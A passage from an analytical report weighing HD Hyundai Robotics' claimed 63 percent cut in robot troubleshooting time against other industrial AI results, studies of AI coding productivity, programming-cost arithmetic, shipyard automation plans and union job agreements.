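Until HD Hyundai Robotics runs such a test, outsiders can judge the 63 percent cut only by comparing it with other results. Several manufacturers have published figures for AI that helps people find faults or repair machines. Two studies from 2026 compared programmers who started using AI with others who had not.

### Other HD Hyundai businesses

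The group's construction equipment business, then called Hyundai Doosan Infracore, reported a larger time saving after a year of using DI360, the data platform it developed with Palantir. Processing the data on machines it had shipped used to take three weeks, and DI360 made the analysis possible in one day, according to Moon in *Half of European Customers Use Maximum Output*. That is a 95 percent cut, from almost the same starting point as the robot maker's 21.5 days.

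But the figure covers only the analysis. If the data show that a part wears out too early, and redesigning, making and fitting a better one takes another 182 days, the whole process would fall from 203 days to 183, or by about 10 percent. The company said faster analysis had sped up its work on longer-lasting parts and preventive maintenance, but gave no figures for either.

DI360 dates from 2020, before companies had today's kind of AI agents, so the saving came from bringing scattered data together. Part of HD Hyundai Robotics' improvement may have come from that too.

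The only evidence from the group's oil refiner, HD Hyundai Oilbank, is a general statement from January 2026, in which HD Hyundai and Palantir wrote that their work had brought "tangible results" in choosing crude oil, analysing sensor data and predictive maintenance, which means repairing equipment before it fails. They gave no numbers. Palantir had an interest in the refiner's success as a shareholder as well as a supplier. Kim (2021) reported in *US Palantir invests in Hyundai Oilbank* that the group sold it the shares to win stable investors before a planned stock market listing.

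### Fault diagnosis at Daikin

In April 2025 the Japanese air-conditioner maker Daikin began testing an agent from Hitachi at a factory in Sakai, near Osaka. When a technician finds a faulty pump or valve, the agent displays a suggested cause and repair on a tablet. In a preliminary test it answered within 10 seconds with more than 90 percent accuracy, according to Hitachi (2025).

The test was small. The agent diagnosed five failure situations for five types of equipment, which could mean 5 or 25 diagnoses, and two experienced technicians rated the answers on a five-point scale. Even if they had instead judged 25 diagnoses right or wrong and found 23 right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true accuracy would be 75 to 98 percent.

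Two Hitachi researchers, Yoshimura and Nonaka (2026), later described the result differently in *Industrial AI Agents Beyond RAG*. They reported a recall of 90 percent, where recall is the share of the experts' answers that also appeared in the agent's output. The same language model, GPT-4o, reached 67 percent when it had only the maintenance records. An agent can raise its recall by listing more possible causes, but a technician then has to check them all.

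In one case, a measuring cylinder received 530 grams of refrigerant instead of 500. Given only the records, the model attributed the error to a valve but couldn't identify which one. The full agent listed two solenoid valves and an automatic valve, so a technician would know which parts to check first.

The full agent did better because it also had the factory's design drawings, converted into a network of linked components, and used a safety-engineering method for tracing how the parts of a system affect each other. Searching old cases alone worked for known faults. For a fault that resembled an old one, the model identified a blockage but not its location, and for a new fault it gave the wrong cause. If HD Hyundai Robotics' agents rely mainly on past repairs, they may have the same weakness.

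Hitachi also says the agent is at least as good as an average technician. The evidence for this is the experts' praise, since Yoshimura and Nonaka give scores only for the two AI systems. According to a sponsored article by the science writer Moriyama, people still had to interpret the drawings and enter the connections between parts, and the 10 seconds don't include that work.

Moriyama wrote that the higher accuracy directly shortens the search for causes and solutions, but neither Moriyama nor Hitachi gives before-and-after repair times. After the trial, Hitachi began testing the technology with Mitsubishi Chemical at the end of 2025 and released a commercial product in February 2026.

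### Repair time and search time

Siemens has published the company figure most comparable to HD Hyundai Robotics'. Its maintenance assistant saved an average of 25 percent of "reactive maintenance time" in the first pilots, according to Siemens (2025). Reactive maintenance is work on equipment that has already failed. Siemens announced the result before a trade fair and didn't give the number of pilots or repairs, or say whether the time includes waiting for spare parts.

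In the same announcement, Siemens estimated that another of its assistants speeds up writing code for industrial controllers by 60 percent. This could mean 60 percent less time, or 60 percent more code per hour, which would cut the time for the same code by 37.5 percent. Under either reading, the gain is larger than the one Siemens reported for repairing machines, which also involves physical work.

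Siemens reported that Sachsenmilch, a German dairy, saved a sum "in the low six figures" by using Siemens software to detect a faulty pump early. One pump is not enough to estimate an average saving, and nobody can convert the sum into repair time without knowing what a day's stoppage costs the dairy.

The largest percentages come from searching for information. Engineers at three Cosmo Oil refineries in Japan used to spend 70 to 80 percent of their time collecting maintenance data, a job that now takes minutes, according to Plant Services' *Centralized data platform slashes maintenance hours at Cosmo Oil refineries* (2025). Eliminating that job would give the engineers 3.3 to 5 times as many hours for everything else. It would speed up repairs only if the repairs had been waiting for those engineers or their data.

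Hyundai Motor Group, the car maker, announced in August 2026 that AI had cut the time its engineers spend finding and reviewing crash-test material by 90 percent. PYMNTS's *Hyundai Cuts Crash Test Review Time by 90% With AI* (2026) reports that the company had been building the data platform this required since 2019. The 90 percent figure doesn't cover running the crash tests or improving the designs, which the engineers still have to do.

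Some similar-looking figures are only targets. Posco Future M, a Korean maker of battery materials, agreed in October 2026 to use Palantir's Foundry and AIP. It aims to improve its response to customers by more than 60 percent, raise manufacturing productivity by 30 percent and halve product development time (Jung, 2026, *Posco Future M adopts Palantir AI platforms*). The company will start with sales and marketing before considering using the software in its factories. HD Hyundai Robotics' 63 percent is stronger evidence than these targets because the company presents it as a result.

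| Company | What it measured | Reported change | Number of cases | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD Hyundai Robotics | Average time to solve a problem | 63% less | Unknown | Time before August 2026 |
| Hyundai Doosan Infracore | Time to process machine data | 95% less | Unknown | Its earlier method |
| Daikin and Hitachi | Experts' answers that the AI also gave | 90% instead of 67% | Five failure situations on five types of equipment | The same model without drawings |
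| Siemens | Time spent on reactive maintenance | 25% less | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cosmo Oil | Time spent collecting data | From 70–80% of working time to minutes | Three refineries | Its earlier method |
| Hyundai Motor | Time to find and review crash-test material | 90% less | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of these figures come from companies that sell or use the software. These companies choose which results to announce and are unlikely to publicize a pilot that saved only 3 percent. The published figures are therefore probably higher than what a typical company achieves.

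### A software company that doubled its output

Studies with a comparison group can separate the effect of AI from other changes. The two described here are about programmers rather than repair technicians, but programmers, like robot engineers, can now get a proposed change from an agent quickly, and somebody still has to check it before it goes into use.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed software changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

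The average developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That is a before-and-after comparison of the kind HD Hyundai Robotics has published. To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change among developers who started using AI − change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

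If a new deadline raises everyone's output by 10 percent, for example, the subtraction removes that rise. The analysis covered 564 developers, of whom 451 started using AI during the study and 113 never did. Those who adopted AI early had already been unusually productive, so comparing each developer with their own earlier output also prevented a misleading result.

The researchers' main estimate was that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The rest of the rise occurred among users and non-users at the same time, mostly in early 2026. AI may also have caused some of that, for example through software that reviews everyone's code, so the true effect on the company's output is between 1.46 and 2.09.

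Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Under two stricter methods, the estimated average effect of starting to use AI was only 14 and 18 percent, and neither estimate was clearly distinguishable from chance. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows with use.

The gains were uneven. The heaviest users produced about three times as much as before, average users 5 to 26 percent more, and light users no more. Output rose by 44 percent in code repositories started since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. A robot maker might see a similar difference between new robots and old ones with poorly documented programs.

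Keeping up with reviews became harder. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and the typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many changes without commenting. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

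The company had favourable conditions, including unlimited access to AI tools and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper limit for other companies rather than an average.

### From more code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the gains from AI between 2022 and 2026 among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal data to determine when each developer started using AI.

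It was hard to find people for comparison because a developer who shows no sign of using AI may be using it privately. The researchers therefore compared each new user with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier. Both had been about equally active during the previous 12 weeks. To check the method, the researchers also applied it to coding tools without AI.

The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, which suggests code while a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task alone. The more finished the product, the smaller the combined effect of all three:

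| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The 180 percent rise in coding activity is measured in commits, while releases rose 30 percent. Developers might be putting more improvements into each release, in which case 30 percent understates the benefit. But Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months.

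Their explanation is a bottleneck. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work, such as reviewing, and one is a poor substitute for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is close to zero when two inputs are almost useless without each other. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight, the output of a stage is

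*Y* = (½ *X*⁻³ + ½ *H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *X* is the work arriving from the previous stage and *H* is the human effort. Both start at 1, and the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If AI doubles *X* while *H* stays the same, *Y* rises by only 21 percent. Multiplying *X* by ten raises it by 26 percent, and even an unlimited *X* cannot add more than that.

For robots, *X* could be the agents' proposals and *H* the engineers' tests on the customer's production line. Ten proposals overnight help little if the factory allows only one test a week. However, Demirer and colleagues note that software is the most advanced use of generative AI so far and warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields.

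### Why the results have no common scale

Converting an accuracy score into days requires knowing how much time a wrong answer adds. Suppose a repair takes 5 days if the first diagnosis is right and 12 if it is wrong, because the engineer has to wait for another production stop. Raising the accuracy from 67 to 90 percent, the improvement at Daikin, would cut the average repair time by 22 percent, from 7.3 days to 5.7. If the technician works beside the machine and can try the next repair an hour later, the same improvement would save an average of only about 14 minutes per fault.

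The speed of an answer can be just as misleading. An agent that finds the cause in 10 seconds instead of two hours cuts the time for that step by more than 99 percent. If the whole case takes 21.5 days, this saves less than half a percent of the total time, unless finding the cause sooner also avoids a wait.

Output per worker can rise even as each case takes longer. Developers at the software company produced more pull requests, but those labelled as written with AI took 22 percent longer from the first saved change to completion than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after He and colleagues allowed for size. The label wasn't assigned at random, so the AI-written changes may have been harder in other ways, but reviewers were also much busier than before.

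In the long run, a repair service's engineers can't close more cases than customers report. If HD Hyundai Robotics gets the same number of complaints with the same staff, resolution time can fall by 63 percent while repairs per engineer stay the same. Customers benefit from the faster repairs, but no gain would appear in a study of output per worker.

### How unusual a 63 percent cut is

A 63 percent cut is high for a whole repair but not for a single step. It is well above the 25 percent that Siemens reports for reactive maintenance and well below the cuts of 90 percent or more in searching and data processing. The result is therefore more remarkable if HD Hyundai Robotics counted the 7.9 days from a customer's complaint to a working robot than if it counted only the work of improving a program.

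If the 63 percent figure covers the whole process, the agents must have removed a bottleneck, or something else shortened the waiting. It is plausible that the agents removed one. AI helps most when it relieves the later steps that hold up work, according to an MIT Sloan article on research by Demirer and colleagues. Simulation could do this for robots by reducing factory visits.

The 63 percent cut is also larger than most researchers have measured. A paper by He and colleagues lists earlier randomised trials in which programmers completed separate tasks 21 to 56 percent faster with AI. It also lists a study in which experienced programmers were 19 percent slower and another that found no significant change. Many of these studies tested older tools, so they are a better guide to how much results vary than to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

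Company figures aren't always higher than controlled ones, as Siemens' 25 percent shows. The software company is a better guide to how much a simple before-and-after figure can exaggerate, because both estimates cover the same developers. Their output rose to 2.09 times its old level, and He and colleagues could attribute a factor of 1.46 to AI, which is about half of the rise on a logarithmic scale.

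If the same share applied to HD Hyundai Robotics, the agents would have made troubleshooting 1.7 times as fast instead of 2.7 times, and reduced the average from 21.5 days to about 12.9. That 40 percent cut would still save a customer more than a week. The share could easily be different for robots, and He and colleagues' range includes the possibility that AI caused the entire rise.

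## What changes for robot engineers and programming costs

When HD Hyundai Robotics announced the time savings, it also said it plans to train its field engineers as "on-site solution experts," Ko reported. Until now the engineers have programmed, installed and commissioned robots. In the new role they would also define problems and solve them with AI. The company has not said how many engineers it will train, what the training involves or when it starts.

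### The new role

Defining a problem can matter more than programming quickly. The casting robot's line produced 78 castings an hour instead of 90, and the customer blamed the robot. Suppose a washing machine further down the line can clean only 80 castings an hour. Even a perfect new robot program would then add only two castings an hour. An engineer hired to find the problem would time the whole line first. One hired to speed up the robot might never discover the washing machine's limit, and an agent that reads only the robot's program can't.

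Robot engineers would need to learn how to measure a production line and how the machines next to the robot work. They would also have to use simulation, check an agent's evidence and write repair records that the next agent can use. Some would need to understand costs too, because improving a part holder is sometimes cheaper than improving the program. Recommending this could be awkward for them, since their employer sells robots and AI rather than part holders.

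Robot engineers would probably spend less time reading programs line by line and adjusting an arm's path by trial and error. But they would still need those skills to review an agent's proposals. An engineer who has never taught a robot to avoid an obstacle may not think to ask why an old program contains a detour. New engineers are most at risk of not developing these skills, because they usually learn on simple cases, such as a fixed wait that is too long, and agents are likely to handle those best.

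The company could preserve these skills by having engineers solve one case in ten without an agent. If such a case took the old 21.5 days and the others 7.9, the average would be

0.9 × 7.9 + 0.1 × 21.5 = 9.3 days.

Customers would wait 1.4 days longer on average. Practising on closed cases in simulation would avoid that delay, although it wouldn't teach anyone to notice a loose air hose.

### What halving programming costs would save

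HD Hyundai Robotics expects the new way of working to cut programming costs by more than 50 percent. It has not said whether these are its own costs or its customers', or whether they include the cost of the agents and the engineers who check them.

HD Hyundai Robotics has not published programming's share of the cost of an installed robot, which determines how much a cut in programming costs would save overall. If programming makes up 10 percent of the total, halving its cost saves 5 percent, and if it makes up 30 percent, the saving is 15 percent. The share varies widely because a robot that moves boxes between two fixed places needs a much shorter program than one that welds a car body alongside five other robots.

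It also depends on how often the program changes. Suppose that a customer pays 80 million won for a robot with its gripper, fence and installation, and 20 million for the first program. For comparison, HD Hyundai Robotics' revenue from January to September 2026, as given by AFPBB News, comes to about 38 million won for each robot it made, and the gripper and fence usually cost extra. If every later change to the program costs 2 million won, halving all programming costs has this effect:

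| Later changes | Total cost | Spent on programming | Saved by halving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million won | 20 million won | 10% |
| 10 | 120 million won | 40 million won | 17% |
| 50 | 200 million won | 120 million won | 30% |

The forecast therefore matters much more to a factory that changes its products every few weeks than to one that makes the same part for ten years.

The cost of the agents reduces the saving. If a programming job takes 40 hours at 100,000 won an hour, it costs 4 million won. Cutting the work to 16 hours saves 60 percent of the labour cost, but if software and data maintenance add 400,000 won per job, the total falls by only 50 percent. Much of that added cost is fixed, so a company with few robots to program may save nothing.

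### Why fewer days do not mean equally lower costs

The 63 percent cut in troubleshooting time doesn't make the cost forecast more certain, because much of the time saved may be waiting time rather than labour. The agent and simulation shortened the casting robot's repair from 12 days to 5, a 58 percent cut. If the engineer spent one of those 5 days reviewing and simulating the proposal and another at the factory, labour fell by only 33 percent, from 3 days to 2.

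The customer gains more than this from the shorter wait, though that gain doesn't appear in the robot maker's programming costs. The robot reached its target a week earlier. At 12 extra castings an hour over five 16-hour working days, that comes to 960 extra castings.

An agent could also make a programming job cost less without getting the new program onto the robot any sooner. For example, it could save an engineer ten hours of programming on a robot whose line stops only on Saturdays, when the new program can be installed.

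### Programming 3,000 robots

The group's own shipyards stand to gain a lot from cheaper programming. HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, its main shipbuilder, runs about 260 robots and expects to have nearly 3,000 by 2030. Shin Sang-beom, an executive at the shipbuilder, gave these figures at its Ulsan yard on 5 November, according to 최 (2026), in *HD현대중공업 "내년 상반기 '피지컬AI' 기반 로봇 모델 현장 적용"*. Most industrial robots now in shipyards follow fixed programs, and workers have to set them up again when the position, the shape of the steel or the welding conditions change.

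Building the robots should be easier than programming them. The shipyard needs about 2,740 more in four years, or 685 a year, while HD Hyundai Robotics made 6,540 in nine months. For programming, suppose that each robot needs four hours of changes a month and that an engineer works 1,800 hours a year:

| Robots | Hours of changes a year | Engineers needed | Engineers needed if agents halve the hours |
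|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 12,480 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 3,000 | 144,000 | 80 | 40 |

To look after 3,000 robots with seven engineers, the shipyard would have to cut the time per change by 91 percent. Halving that time would help a great deal, but the shipyard would still need 33 more engineers, whose skills are scarce.

The shipbuilder is also trying to make robots that need less programming. Asia Business Daily's *Robots Take Over Tasks Once Done by Six Workers* describes a welding robot in Ulsan that gets its positions from design drawings, so nobody has to enter them by hand. This works less well outdoors, where workers join the blocks into a ship, because steel can bend during assembly and no longer match the drawing. Shin put the automation rate at about 75 percent for indoor work and 15 percent for outdoor welding. He thinks predicting how the steel will bend could raise the outdoor rate to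 at least 60 to 65 percent by 2028.

Shin also promised a robot that senses its surroundings and adjusts its own welding current, voltage and speed. The shipbuilder plans to present the first model at the end of 2026 and use it in production in the first half of 2027. If the robot works, engineers will no longer need some of the programs they now adjust, with or without Palantir's agents. HD Hyundai has not said whether it will use the troubleshooting agents for its shipyard robots.

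In 2025, Inil Kim described the group's plan for a "fully autonomous shipyard by 2030" in *Use Cases of DT / AI / Robotics Technologies in Shipyards*. But HD Hyundai more recently told 류 that it expects robots to become autonomous only under certain conditions, with people stepping in when something goes wrong. Under that plan, the yard will still need people who can find out why a robot has stopped.

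### Jobs

More than 500 skilled workers retire from HD Hyundai Heavy Industries every year, adding up to over 2,000 by 2030. Shin said the robots are meant to help new workers do their jobs more safely and efficiently, not to reduce staff. He said workers worried at first about losing their jobs but now say the work has become easier.

The shipbuilder wants to raise productivity by more than 30 percent by 2030 with its current number of workers. It also wants to cut costs by at least 10 percent, roughly the price advantage that Shin attributes to Chinese yards. A yard that is 30 percent more productive can build 30 percent more with the same staff, or the same amount with 23 percent fewer people. The company has announced that it will keep its staff and build more, but it will need enough orders to keep everyone busy. If orders fall, it could still reduce its workforce without layoffs by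 not replacing people who retire.

Song Young-hoon, an executive at HD Hyundai Robotics, also told 류 that the aim is not to replace people. But he said that robots would reduce the dependence on skilled welders, and that keeping the business going with a smaller workforce was the more urgent task. One worker in Ulsan already operates two or three robots from a tablet, and a small robot for confined spaces does about four times as much in a day as a person. *1200t 블록 옮기고 용접까지···로봇이 바꾸는 조선소* (이승용, 2026) reported a smaller gain in the yard's panel work, where welding robots tripled productivity.

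The shipyard's workers have sought guarantees. In February 2026 the company and its union set up a joint council on industrial change and job security, with weekly meetings, according to Asia Business Daily's *HD Hyundai Heavy Industries Labor and Management Launch Joint Council*. A draft wage agreement in September covered AI, the hiring of production workers in 2027, and 60 days' notice of dismissals, according to 이보람 (2026), *HD현대중공업 노사, 120일 만에 잠정합의… 조합원당 4000만원 보상 효과*.

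Union members approved a second draft deal on 27 October by 4,253 votes out of 7,724 (55 percent). *HD현대중공업, 5개월 만에 임단협 타결···기본급 12만원 인상* (이건우, 2026) reported that the deal commits both sides to a special agreement on automation and digitalisation. The vote is weak evidence of what workers think of robots, because the same deal raised basic pay by 120,000 won a month.

The conflict has been more open at the car maker Hyundai Motor, a separate company. Its union accused the company of using automation to cut labour costs and increase profits, according to People Matters' *Hyundai's humanoids plan sparks union protests*. Lee Sang-heon, a director at the International Labour Organization, called the union's opposition a "typical bargaining tactic" and urged workers to learn new skills. In July 2026, Yoo reported in *S. Korea* on the car maker's first strike over the humanoid robot Atlas.

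A month later, Hyundai Motor agreed to hire 500 technical workers over two years. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) described the deal as a compromise between automation and job security. Bargaining can evidently win new jobs even at a company investing heavily in robots, but this commitment covers only two years.

For HD Hyundai Robotics' engineers, the immediate risk seems small because the company is growing quickly. If it keeps up the pace of the first nine months, it will make about 8,720 robots in 2026, 91 percent more than in 2025. Even if agents halved the programming time for each robot, total programming hours would fall by only about 5 percent, assuming the company's engineers program the same share of its robots as before. The risk will increase if sales stop growing while the agents keep improving.

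Experienced engineers and welders can also bargain with what they know. Shin said workers' know-how and data from the yard are the key to physical AI, and Song's colleagues want to turn what individual welders know into a company asset. A welder judges a weld partly by the sound and the sparks, which are hard to describe in a manual. A company depends less on these workers once it has recorded enough of their knowledge, so they have good reason to ask for job guarantees or a share of the gains before then.

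### What each company stands to gain

HD Hyundai Robotics had a net loss of 4.4 billion won in the first nine months of 2026, only 1.8 percent of its revenue. If it spent 8.8 billion won on programming in that time, or 3.5 percent of revenue, halving that spending would have let it break even, not counting the cost of the agents.

Faster work could also reduce HD Hyundai Robotics' income. If customers pay for an engineer by the day, a repair that takes two days instead of three brings in a third less. The company could keep part of the saving by charging a fixed price per repair or selling a yearly contract. Ahn, its chief technology officer, told Lim that it wants to expand its "physical AI solutions business". The engineers' new role fits that plan because someone who looks for problems across a whole factory will also find more that the company can sell.

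Palantir gains HD Hyundai as a software customer, and its plan to connect the company's robots to AIP could make robot buyers users of the platform too. If 1,000 robots a year came with a subscription costing 1 million won annually, annual subscription revenue would grow by 1 billion won each year as long as customers renewed. Neither company has published a price or said whether robot owners would pay Palantir, HD Hyundai or both.

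Krishnaswamy, a senior architect at Palantir, told 오 in October that combining the knowledge Korean companies have gathered in their factories could produce world-leading AI models for manufacturing. Such a model might help HD Hyundai's engineers with faults they have never seen, but it might also help their competitors, depending on who owns it and who may buy access. HD Hyundai should settle those terms before it contributes its repair records.

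The joint steering committee will choose the next projects, and its executives all benefit from results that look good quickly. Days per case are much easier to measure than an engineer's ability to manage without the agent. The committee could correct for this by also asking customers and field engineers which problems they most want solved.
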